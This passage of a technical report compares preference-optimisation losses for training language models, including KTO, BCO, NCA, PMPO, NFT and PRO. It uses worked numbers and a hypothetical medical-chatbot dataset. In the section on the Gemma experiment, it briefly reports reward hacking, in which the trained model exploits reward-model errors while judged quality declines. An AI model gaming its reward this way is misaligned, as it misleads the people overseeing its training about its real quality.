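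In another test, they used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, with only one response per prompt. This removed 72 per cent of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1 per cent of cases, compared with 60.0 per cent for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are about 3.6 points each, so it is safest to conclude that KTO did about as well as DPO with far less data. With all the responses, KTO reached 65.2 per cent. Human judges saw a larger difference between KTO with all the responses and DPO. They preferred the model's answers to the dataset's in 72.9 per cent of 214 comparisons for KTO and 62.1 per cent for DPO.

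These results come from datasets with few good responses or equal numbers of good and bad ones. A typical mixed dataset has many good responses and few bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the 4 to 3 ratio worked best whichever group was smaller, but they report no scores for data with few bad responses.

### KTO with only good responses

Suppose a team trains only on the doctors' answers, with β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 and z₀ held at 0. The loss on each answer is 1 − σ(0.1ρ). The last column shows the weight under the zero-reward loss, −log σ(0.1ρ), from earlier in the report.

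| Log-ratio ρ | KTO loss | KTO weight | Zero-reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

Both losses give an answer less weight as it becomes more probable, and by a log-ratio of 40 they weight it equally. When an answer becomes less probable, the zero-reward loss gives it more weight, which helps to recover it, whereas KTO gives it less. If other training in the same run lowers a doctor's answer to a log-ratio of −40, KTO gives it no more weight than an answer the model has already learned.

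SFT, by contrast, has a constant weight and no reference model. KTO's limit is also stricter for long answers, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training makes each token about 10 per cent more probable, the log-ratio is roughly 4 for a 40-token answer and 40 for a 400-token one. The short answer then has a weight of 0.024, but the long one has a weight of only 0.0018 and contributes almost nothing to further training. A team whose doctors write detailed answers would need a smaller β to learn as much from them.

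A smaller β also brings KTO closer to SFT. With β = 0.01, the weight hardly changes, falling from 0.0025 at a log-ratio of 0 to 0.0024 at 40, so the loss behaves like a scaled-down SFT loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues confirmed this by running KTO on good responses alone.

| Training on good responses | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.0 | 33.2 | 25.4 | 7.2 | 29.7 |
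| KTO, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 5.5 | 31.1 |
| KTO, β = 0.01 | 1.5 | 33.4 | 26.5 | 5.3 | 29.6 |

KTO's higher average at β = 0.1 comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other five tests, it averaged slightly lower than SFT. With only positive examples, KTO offers at best a gentler form of imitation than SFT.

### When only some prompts have bad responses

Suppose the medical chatbot's dataset has 1,000 refusal pairs and 19,000 doctors' answers. Splitting each pair into two records gives a total of 20,000 good responses and 1,000 bad ones. With λ_D = 1, the balancing rule sets λ_U between 13.3 and 20.

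This balances the dataset as a whole but unbalances the refusal prompts. At the start of training, each preferred refusal has a weight of 0.025, while the rejected response to the same request has a weight of 0.33 to 0.5. DPO would weight the two equally. Even equal weights reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so weighting the rejected response 13 to 20 times as heavily is a serious risk. The team could instead balance good and bad responses separately for each source, with equal weights within each refusal pair and an independent weight on the doctors' answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow for more complex weighting schemes but did not test one like this.

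Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when good and bad responses answer different kinds of request. They took good responses from one UltraFeedback task, based on shared chatbot conversations, and bad ones from another, a collection of standard language tasks. They varied the share of data whose prompts had both good and bad responses. When that share was 25 per cent, KTO made the model worse than the SFT baseline on the task that supplied the bad responses, while their own method improved on the baseline.

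### Binary classifier optimisation

That method is binary classifier optimisation (BCO), the source of MPO's quality loss. It trains the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones by implicit reward. Jung and colleagues justify this by comparing its loss with DPO's. If a pair's preferred response has an implicit reward of a and its rejected response one of b, the two classification losses add up to

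−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log(1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b)

The DPO loss, log(1 + e^(b−a)), is the same expression without the last two terms. Those terms are always positive, so the classification loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers that bound. The classification loss is also a sum of separate terms for each response, so a developer can compute it without pairs.

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a baseline δ from both rewards. They show that the best value for one pair is the midpoint between a and b. For single records, they use the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all good responses and that of all bad ones, and smooth it over time. In the first worked pair, the implicit rewards after training were 0.2 and −1.0, and the DPO loss was 0.263. The classification loss is 0.911 without a baseline and 0.875 with δ = −0.4. The full loss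 for each record is

Good response: −log σ(βρ − δ)

Bad response: −w(x) log σ(δ − βρ)

The weight w(x) adjusts for differences between the prompts of good and bad responses. A small classifier estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to a good response, and w(x) is that probability divided by the probability that it belongs to a bad one. If the classifier's estimate for a prompt is 80 per cent, a bad response to that prompt gets a weight of 4, compared with 0.25 if the estimate is 20 per cent.

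In a simulation of user feedback, Jung and colleagues labelled GPT-3.5 answers as good if they had the top helpfulness score of 5 and bad otherwise. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the result and compared it with GPT-3.5 itself. Its win rate was 12.2 per cent with the plain classification loss, 13.8 with the baseline added, 14.8 with the prompt weights added, and 16.2 with both. (The last figure used eight prompt classifiers. With one, the paper's table gives 14.6 per cent, but its text gives different figures for the same comparison.)

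They also ran BCO without prompt weights on ordinary preference data, where every prompt has both labels, and it roughly matched DPO. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about dialogue, KTO improved on the SFT model only about half as much as DPO did. This conflicts with the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found that KTO matched or beat DPO and that replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one like BCO's worked poorly. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so the choice between these methods probably depends on the dataset.

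A drawback of BCO's baseline is that if every implicit reward in the dataset falls by the same amount, δ eventually falls with them and the loss returns to its earlier value. BCO therefore constrains each response's likelihood relative to the rest of the dataset, but not the general level of likelihood. KTO avoids this by never letting z₀ go below zero, so a general fall brings the good responses below the baseline and raises their loss.

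For the medical chatbot, BCO's prompt weights would change little. Every refusal request has one good and one bad response, so the classifier should give both labels equal odds, which makes the weight about 1. Ordinary medical questions have no bad responses to reweight. On positive-only data the midpoint is undefined. Using the average reward of the good responses instead would make the baseline rise as fast as the rewards, so the average weight would stay near 0.05 and learning would no longer slow as rewards rise.

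### Baselines from scored responses

Some datasets give each response a numerical score instead of a good or bad label. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, propose a loss for prompts with K scored responses, called noise contrastive alignment (NCA). With r_i for the score of response i, the loss is

L = −Σ_i [w_i log σ(βρ_i) + (1/K) log σ(−βρ_i)], with w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

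The first term pushes each implicit reward up with a strength that depends on the response's score, and the second pushes it down with a fixed strength. The constant α controls how much the scores matter. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two terms balance at βρ_i = log(K w_i). This equals r_i/α minus a baseline, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K responses to the same prompt.

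For a preference pair, Chen and colleagues let α approach zero, which gives the preferred response w = 1 and the rejected one w = 0. The preferred response then has a target implicit reward of log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, a response at this target is 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. The loss rises if the preferred response's probability goes above or below the target, so NCA counteracts likelihood displacement.

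A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with NCA on scored responses got 7.52 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 7.34 with DPO and 7.12 with KTO. On AlpacaEval, NCA was slightly behind DPO, at 90.3 against 90.6. In these runs NCA used the scores of all the responses, while standard DPO used only one pair per prompt, so NCA had more information to learn from.

When a prompt has only one response, K = 1 and w = 1 whatever the score, so the target is log 1 = 0. NCA would then keep the response at its starting probability, whether it is a doctor's answer or a harmful one.

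Richemond and colleagues obtain the baseline from a second network, V(x), which learns to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt. As Faye and colleagues set it out, the loss is

L = ½(r − V(x) − βρ)²

This method accepts one scored response per prompt, but it needs the scores to vary. If every doctor's answer has a score of 1, the loss is zero when V(x) = 1 and the policy is unchanged. Adding bad responses to the refusal requests does not help, because V can learn to predict 1 for ordinary medical questions and a lower score for refusal requests, in which case the policy would still learn nothing from the doctors' answers.

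Faye and colleagues describe training this network jointly with the policy as unstable. Their own method, reward partitioning, instead uses the estimate of Z(x) mentioned earlier, a sum over the prompt's scored responses:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/β)

Squared-error training then pushes each response's log-ratio towards r/β − log Ẑ(x). Even when a prompt has several responses, Ẑ(x) includes only those in the dataset, whose reference probabilities are tiny, so the targets would move nearly all the model's probability onto them. In the worked pair, with reference log-probabilities of −40 and −42, suppose the scores are 1 and −1 and β = 1. Then log Ẑ(x) is −38.98, and the target log-ratios are +39.98 for the good response and +37.98 for the bad one, so training would start by raising both almost equally strongly. With the same scores and α = 1, NCA's targets for the implicit reward are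 +0.57 and −1.43.

Faye and colleagues report that reward partitioning consistently outperforms SFT, KTO and the learned-baseline method on data with several scored responses per prompt. This result is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, unless the implementation differs or training stops long before reaching the targets.

Scores also supply the rating gap g that Viano and colleagues add to preference pairs. One of their losses is

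L = −log σ(m) + (g − m)²/(2s²)

Here s² is the assumed variance of the noise in the ratings, so more reliable ratings have a greater effect. Because the two terms are separate, rankings and ratings can come from different prompts. But both terms depend on the margin m, so neither applies to a single response.

Guo and colleagues write that KTO doesn't support scores and that NCA is incompatible with binary labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest adapting scored data for KTO by labelling responses that score above some threshold good and the rest bad, and giving more weight to extreme scores.

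| Method | Source of the baseline | Labels | Effect of a record with one good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Mismatched pairs in the batch, never below zero | Good or bad | Raises its probability, with fading weight |
| BCO | Midpoint of average good and bad rewards | Good or bad | Raises it, if the dataset also has bad responses |
| NCA | Scores of other responses to the prompt | Scores or pairs | Holds it at its starting value |
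| Learned baseline (Richemond and colleagues) | A second network | Scores | None, if the network can predict the score |
| Reward partitioning | Scored responses to the prompt | Scores | Raises it, whatever the score |

### What a pair loses when it is split

KTO and BCO can train on preference pairs by treating the preferred response as good and the rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. If a reviewer compares two answers about a painkiller, one recommending twice the correct dose and the other ten times, the preferred answer is still dangerous. After the pair is split, KTO gives that answer the same weight as a good answer written by a doctor. When both answers are excellent, KTO makes the opposite error and trains the model against the slightly weaker one.

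Splitting a pair also discards the information that both responses answered the same prompt, so the reward still partly reflects how hard the prompt was.

The way KTO distributes its gradient partly compensates for this. When the worked pair has reached log-probabilities of −45 and −67, DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.012. KTO with z₀ = 0 gives the preferred response 0.023 and the rejected one 0.007, so it pushes the preferred response up more than three times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. This doesn't guarantee that good responses keep their likelihood. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both fall if the learning rate is too high.

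"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also argues that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. Suppose 60 per cent of reviewers prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, while the reference model makes B 100 times as probable as A. With β = 0.1, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, so B remains more probable. KTO with equal weights keeps increasing the odds of A. However, DPO also moves a long way towards the majority's choice, and it stops where its implicit rewards match the 60 to 40 split. KTO has no such stopping point, so the minority's preference eventually has no effect.

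Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better than KTO when preference data has little noise and few contradictions. One reviewer applying a clear refusal policy might produce such data. A team could keep DPO for the refusal pairs and use KTO only for unpaired records. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, a preferred refusal would start with a weight of 0.05 and a doctor's answer with 0.025. Setting λ_D = 2 would make the two weights equal.

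## Separate terms for good and bad examples

KTO and the other pointwise losses judge each response against a baseline. Preference-based MPO (PMPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, does without one. It raises the log-probability of good responses, lowers that of bad ones, and adds an explicit KL term to limit how far the model moves. Training maximises

α E_good[log π_θ(y|x)] − (1 − α) E_bad[log π_θ(y|x)] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

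where E_good and E_bad are averages over the good and bad examples. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and β sets the weight of the KL term. No term needs a pair, so a doctor's answer can enter the first term and a user-reported answer the second. (The name comes from maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm unrelated to the Mixed Preference Optimization described earlier.)

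### Why the standard derivation uses only good examples

PMPO starts from the probability of success. Let S be the event that a response is good, and p(S|y,x) the probability of that event for response y. The aim is a policy whose responses succeed as often as possible, so it should maximise E[p(S|y,x)] over its own responses. For any distribution q over responses, the logarithm of this quantity splits into two parts:

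log E_π[p(S|y,x)] = E_q[log(π(y|x) p(S|y,x) / q(y|x))] + KL(q ‖ π(y|S,x))

The KL term cannot be negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the log-probability of success. The expectation-maximisation method improves the policy by updating q and π in turn.

In the expectation step, the policy stays at π_ref and q changes until the KL term is zero. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) p(S|y,x) / s(x)

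where s(x) is the reference model's success rate on the prompt. This q is the distribution of the reference model's successful responses. In the maximisation step, q stays fixed and the policy changes to raise the lower bound. The only part of the bound that depends on θ is E_q[log π_θ(y|x)], so the policy learns to imitate q. The bound was exact at π_ref, so any increase in it also increases the probability of success.

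If each response is labelled good or bad, p(S|y,x) is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Bad responses therefore have no weight in q, and the maximisation step becomes SFT on the good ones.

### Rewriting the target in terms of failures

Abdolmaleki and colleagues bring the bad responses back by substituting 1 − p(F|y,x) for p(S|y,x), where F is failure. The target q does not change, but the quantity to maximise becomes

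(1/s) { E_ref[log π_θ(y|x)] − E_ref[p(F|y,x) log π_θ(y|x)] }

with both averages over the reference model's responses. The first average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant. The second equals the failure rate f = 1 − s multiplied by the average of log π_θ over bad responses. Multiplying everything by s/f, which does not move the maximum for a given prompt, leaves

−E_bad[log π_θ(y|x)] − (1/f) KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

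The model can therefore reach the same target from bad examples alone, provided it also stays close to the reference model. The exact KL weight for each prompt is 1/f, where f is the fraction of the reference model's attempts that fail. The weight is about 1.1 if 90 per cent of attempts fail, and 100 if 1 per cent fail. When failures are rare, a strong KL term is needed to preserve the many good responses. PMPO replaces 1/f with a single constant β, then adds the term for good examples.

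In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only A is labelled good, the target is (1, 0, 0). If only C is labelled bad, the target is (0.625, 0.375, 0), because A and B share C's probability in proportion to their own. Learning from good examples therefore treats the unlabelled response B as a failure, while learning from bad examples treats it as a success.

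### How strong the KL term must be

With α = 0 and C labelled bad, the objective for the example is, apart from a constant,

0.5β log π(A) + 0.3β log π(B) + (0.2β − 1) log π(C)

If β is below 5, the last coefficient is negative and the objective grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero, so there is no finite optimum. At β = 5, which is 1/f for this prompt, the coefficient is zero and the best policy is the exact target. Above 5, C keeps some probability. Each response's probability under the best policy is its coefficient divided by the sum of all three, which gives the results below.

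| Labels | α | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A good | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| C bad | 0 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C bad | 0 | 10 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| A good, C bad | 0.5 | 5 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

These values of β assume that the software averages the negative term over bad examples only. If it averages over all the samples, the negative term shrinks by a factor of f and the threshold is 1 for every prompt, which is the figure Abdolmaleki and colleagues give in their conference summary for learning from negatives alone. A developer who copies a value of β therefore needs to know which average the original code used.

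The KL term also fixes the absolute likelihoods, which DPO leaves undetermined. Separating the good and bad terms is not enough to do this, because with α = 0.5 a preference pair's two terms still add up to half the difference between its log-probabilities. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compare PMPO with IPO, which has the same two likelihood terms up to a constant factor. IPO penalises the variance of the log-ratio, whereas PMPO penalises the average of log(π_ref/π_θ) over the reference model's responses. If all the sampled responses lose the same amount of log-probability, the variance stays the same but PMPO's penalty rises.

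The direction of the divergence matters too. RLHF uses KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which stays finite when the policy gives a response zero probability. Moving from the reference model to (0.625, 0.375, 0) raises this divergence by only 0.22, far too little to offset a term that grows without limit. PMPO uses KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model might write.

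### Calculating the divergence

A language model has too many possible responses to calculate the KL exactly. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead sample a response from the reference model and compare the full next-token distributions of the reference model and the model being trained at every position in it. The comparison at each position is exact, and the only randomness comes from sampling the response. This method requires much more output from the reference model than DPO does. For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, DPO needs one log-probability for the whole response, while the KL term needs 10 million token probabilities.

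Without access to these distributions, a developer can estimate the term from many responses sampled from the reference model. Up to a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is the average NLL of those responses under π_θ, so minimising the estimate amounts to SFT on the reference model's output. The responses need no labels, but there must be enough of them to represent what the model should keep. The researchers call this dependence on a good KL estimate a limitation of learning from negative feedback.

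A fixed dataset creates another problem. Suppose a user-reported answer contains a token to which the reference model gave a probability of 0.05, and no other sample shares the text before it. By the calculation used for C, the token's log-probability has a coefficient of 0.05β − 1, so β must be at least 20 to stop training from lowering its probability. The negative term has no equivalent of DPO's fading weight, and repeated passes over the same record would keep lowering the probability. Ren and Sutherland found the squeezing effect to be strongest in this situation.

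### Tests on functions, control tasks and Gemma

In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues drew four samples from the reference policy, labelled the best two as good and the other two as bad, and updated the reference policy at intervals. They used β = 0.5 with both good and bad examples, β = 0 with only good examples, and β = 2 with only bad examples.

The researchers first tested PMPO on standard mathematical functions with known minimums, where it approached the optimum with good labels, bad labels or both. They then tested it on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, using a learned value function to rank the actions. PMPO matched or beat its parent algorithm on these tasks and performed well when trained on bad examples alone. When the researchers varied β from 0 to 2, learning from bad examples worked well only when β was above 1, while learning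 from good examples hardly depended on β. Without the KL term, training on bad examples could quickly collapse.

The language-model test of PMPO trained Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to human preferences ranked them. Training on both good and bad responses raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and PMPO was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst of the four. GPT-4 also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on held-out prompts.

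Midway through training, GPT-4 began to choose the trained model's answers less often, although the reward had been rising. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The decline began soonest in the version that used both labels. The KL term does not prevent reward hacking here, partly because the reference policy also changes during training.

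The Gemma runs are weak evidence about mixed datasets because every prompt had two good and two bad responses. The labels were also relative, so a response labelled good could still be poor. The same can happen when KTO splits a preference pair into one good and one bad example.

### Robot stacking as a test of mixed data

An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closer. The arm had to stack coloured blocks using camera images, and the data were 140,000 recorded attempts from an earlier training run. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all the attempts and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Each recorded situation had one action with one label, so there were no pairs. They estimated the KL term by imitating all 140,000 attempts, good and bad. The table gives the average reward over 100 test episodes.

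| Training data and terms | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation plus rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Accepted actions added 2 points when combined with imitation alone, but 16 points when rejected actions were also used. The researchers explain that the labelled attempts contained few good examples, while imitation copied many bad ones. The negative term counteracted the bad examples, so the extra good ones could then help.

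This supports the idea that unpaired bad examples can be valuable, but the size of the gain depends on the data. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to produce a strong effect. The doctors' answers in the medical chatbot example are carefully written, so a negative term has far fewer mistakes to correct. The robot's good and bad actions also came from the same set of tasks, whereas the chatbot's bad examples mostly concern requests it should refuse.

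Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) later used PMPO on a larger scale in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft inside a learned simulation of it. They averaged good and bad actions separately, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, and found the balance of the terms highly robust. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game, and it did so in 0.7 per cent of its games, but they did not compare PMPO with another objective.

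Hafner and colleagues also reversed the KL term to KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). By the argument above, this could not limit the negative term on a fixed dataset. But their agent sampled new actions from its current policy, so once an action became rare, it seldom appeared among the bad examples again.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Research on mathematical reasoning provides better evidence about what language models learn from negatives. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and software checked the answers. One copy learned only from the correct solutions and another only from the incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a set of difficult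 competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

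Training on incorrect solutions alone nearly matched the standard algorithms when the model had one attempt at each MATH problem. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, whereas training on correct solutions reduced it. The gain on AIME from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent is only two more problems solved out of 30.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the same softmax effect that Ren and Sutherland say causes squeezing. The effect moves probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model. It helped here because the model sampled its own mistakes, so training seldom pushed down very improbable tokens and stopped penalising a mistake once the model stopped making it. The model was also good enough at mathematics for its next choice to be correct fairly often.

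When the model lacks that knowledge, negative examples seem to help little. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison in domains where the models were weak, and found that training on incorrect answers alone brought no noticeable improvement, while correct answers were a more robust training signal. If a chatbot doesn't know the right dose of a drug, penalising one wrong answer may lead it to another.

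Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, learn from negatives without a KL term. Their method rests on the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its good and bad responses. If s is the model's success rate on a prompt, then

s π_good(y|x) + (1 − s) π_bad(y|x) = π_old(y|x)

In the example with C labelled bad, 0.8 × (0.625, 0.375, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1) gives the original (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Solving for π_bad and training it to fit the bad responses therefore trains π_good as well. With R = π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x), the loss on a bad response is

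−log[(1 − sR)/(1 − s)]

Its weight on the response's log-probability is sR/(1 − sR). For C, this weight starts at 4, falls to 0.67 when C's probability has halved, and approaches zero as that probability does, so the downward push on C fades on its own. The logarithm is undefined if R rises above 1/s, so the researchers clip it to keep training from collapsing.

When Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.6 to 52.8 with correct answers alone and to 59.2 with both correct and incorrect ones. They attribute about 80 per cent of the total gain to positive data. Zhu and colleagues found that, on single attempts at MATH, training on correct solutions alone added 10.9 points, incorrect ones alone 12.5, and PPO, which uses both, 13.4. The two studies seem to conflict because the gains from correct and incorrect answers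 overlap, so the share credited to negatives depends on whether they are added first or last.

The mixture formula uses the success rate for each prompt, which Chen and colleagues estimate from several answers. They discard prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. This rule would exclude positive-only records, so the method would need new samples and a way to check them before it could use the doctors' questions.

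### Setting PMPO's weights for the medical chatbot

PMPO can use all the chatbot's records without new comparisons, but it averages the good and bad examples separately, so a record's weight depends on α and on how many records of its kind there are. With the chatbot's 20,000 good examples and 1,000 bad ones, α = 0.5 gives each bad example 20 times the weight of a good one, much as KTO's class weights would. Setting α to 20/21, or about 0.95, gives every record equal weight. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest 0.5 when both kinds of feedback are equally reliable, and otherwise adjusting α to reflect confidence in each.

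In the derivation, the KL term arises only from bad examples, so the team could leave it out for ordinary medical questions and train on the doctors' answers as in SFT. Keeping the term for those questions would slow imitation of the doctors' answers, as the second row of the table for A, B and C shows. But it might protect ordinary answers from side effects of training against bad refusals, since both kinds of record train the same parameters. None of the PMPO experiments tested this trade-off on a language model.

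If the team also has user-reported answers, the most useful are probably those that are nearly right, such as a fluent answer with the wrong dose. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but incorrect outputs were much more effective than other negative examples. During one critical phase of training, each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. The team would still need a correct answer in the data if the model did not already know the right dose.

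## Restoring the part of the loss that fixes absolute likelihoods

PMPO limits how far a model can move from the reference model by adding a KL term, which developers must estimate from the reference model's own responses. Guo and colleagues obtain a similar limit from DPO itself. They show that the DPO loss already contains a regulariser, a term that keeps the model near the reference model, but DPO computes it only on the two responses in each pair. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), extends the regulariser to all other responses with almost no extra computation.

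### Splitting the DPO loss in two

The split depends on a property of the logistic function: log σ(m) and log σ(−m) differ by exactly m. The DPO loss on a pair with margin m is therefore

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + K(m) + log 2, with K(m) = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m) − log 2

K(m) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). It is zero when the margin m is zero and grows as m moves away from zero in either direction. For the worked pair with a margin of 2, the three parts are −1, 0.434 and 0.693, which add up to the loss of 0.127.

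Guo and colleagues prove the general version for responses drawn from a distribution μ. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of response y. Apart from a constant, the average DPO loss over all pairs is

−β E[s(y) log π_θ(y|x)] + ½ E[K(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]

They call the first term the optimiser and the second the regulariser. The score s(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, minus ½. In the earlier example, C has the highest reward and A the lowest. If all three are equally common under μ and the better response always wins, C scores +⅓, B scores 0 and A scores −⅓ (each response ties with itself). The average score under μ is always zero.

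The optimiser needs only one number per response, so it can also use labels that do not come from comparisons. A good label gives a score of +½ and a bad label gives −½. If four responses to a prompt are rated 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, subtracting their mean of 0.6 gives scores of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3.

The split also explains why DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin m grows. With β = 0.1, the optimiser term pushes the two responses in a pair apart with a constant weight of 0.05. The regulariser term pulls them together with a weight of 0.1 × (σ(m) − ½), which increases with m. At m = 2 this weight is 0.038, so DPO's net weight is 0.012.

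### Why the labelled pair is not enough

On a single pair, the regulariser depends only on the margin. Lowering both log-probabilities by 5 leaves it unchanged, so it cannot keep either response near its starting probability. Guo and colleagues attribute likelihood underdetermination to this truncated regulariser, reasoning that the optimiser contains each response's absolute log-probability. However, the optimiser does not fix the absolute log-probabilities either, because the scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so a constant added to both log-probabilities cancels.

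Adding a third response removes the ambiguity. If the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, their implicit rewards fall relative to the third response's, which changes the regulariser's value. The third response needs no label, because K measures only how much the policy has changed the odds between two responses since training began.

Besides similar embeddings and squeezing, Guo and colleagues suggest that forgetting is a cause of the fall in likelihood. After SFT, both responses in a pair are far more probable than meaningless text, so a model that gradually loses the effects of its earlier training will tend to give both a lower probability.

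### What the complete regulariser fixes

Suppose the regulariser covers every possible response, with weights μ(y) that the developer chooses and an overall strength α. Let μ̂(y) be the share of the labelled data that y makes up, and ŝ(y) its score from the labels. Guo and colleagues show that the best policy, if one exists, satisfies

α E_μ[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) − ½] = ŝ(y) μ̂(y)/μ(y)

for every response y, where the average is over other responses y′. The left side measures how far the policy has raised y relative to the rest, and the right side measures how strongly the labels favour it. Doubling a response's share of the labelled data doubles the right side, so better-supported labels move the policy further.

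The right side is zero for responses without labels, so their probabilities all change by the same factor, C. Responses with positive scores change by a larger factor and those with negative scores by a smaller one, which fixes every absolute probability.

In the example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, suppose the only label is that C beats A. With β = 1, α = 2.25 and equal weights of ⅓, the best policy gives A 0.244, B 0.312 and C 0.443. The probability of B, which is unlabelled, grows by a factor of 1.04. Under DPO, the loss on the same comparison could approach zero with B at almost any probability, as long as A became rare enough relative to C.

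### The hyper response

A language model can produce far too many responses for this regulariser to be practical. Sampling extra responses would be slow, since Guo and colleagues estimate that generation takes 10 to 100 times as long as training. A small sample would also leave most responses out of the regulariser, so underdetermination could return.

PRO instead groups all the unlabelled responses into a single item, the *hyper response* H. Its probability is whatever remains after subtracting the labelled responses:

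π_θ(H|x) = 1 − π_θ(y_w|x) − π_θ(y_l|x)

The reference model's probability for H follows in the same way. The regulariser then compares three items, and all the necessary probabilities come from calculations that DPO already performs.

This shortcut preserves the optimal probability of each labelled response and the total probability of all the others, but not how that total is divided among them. If B in the example stood for two responses with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the complete regulariser would raise them to 0.208 and 0.104. The hyper response fixes only their sum, 0.312, so one could fall to 0.01 while the other rose to 0.30.

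The calculation is even simpler for a real model, because H's implicit reward is effectively zero. The two responses in the worked pair start with log-probabilities of −40 and −42, so H has a probability of 1 to 17 decimal places, and its reward stays near zero unless a labelled response becomes very likely. Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported runs. PRO then in effect compares each labelled response's probability with its starting value.

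With equal weights of ⅓ and α = 2.25, multiplying the PRO loss by four gives, apart from a constant,

L_DPO + K(r̂(y_w)) + K(r̂(y_l))

The table applies this, with β = 0.1, to the four outcomes that DPO could not distinguish and to the best outcome under the new loss.

| Preferred | Rejected | DPO loss | Added terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | −57 | 0.127 | 0.289 | 0.416 |
| −40 | −62 | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.561 |
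| −45 | −67 | 0.127 | 0.667 | 0.794 |
| −60 | −82 | 0.127 | 1.759 | 1.886 |
| −32.4 | −49.6 | 0.199 | 0.140 | 0.339 |

When the total loss is at its minimum, the preferred response is about 1,900 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected one is less probable by the same factor. Moving either probability further would reduce the DPO loss but increase the total loss.

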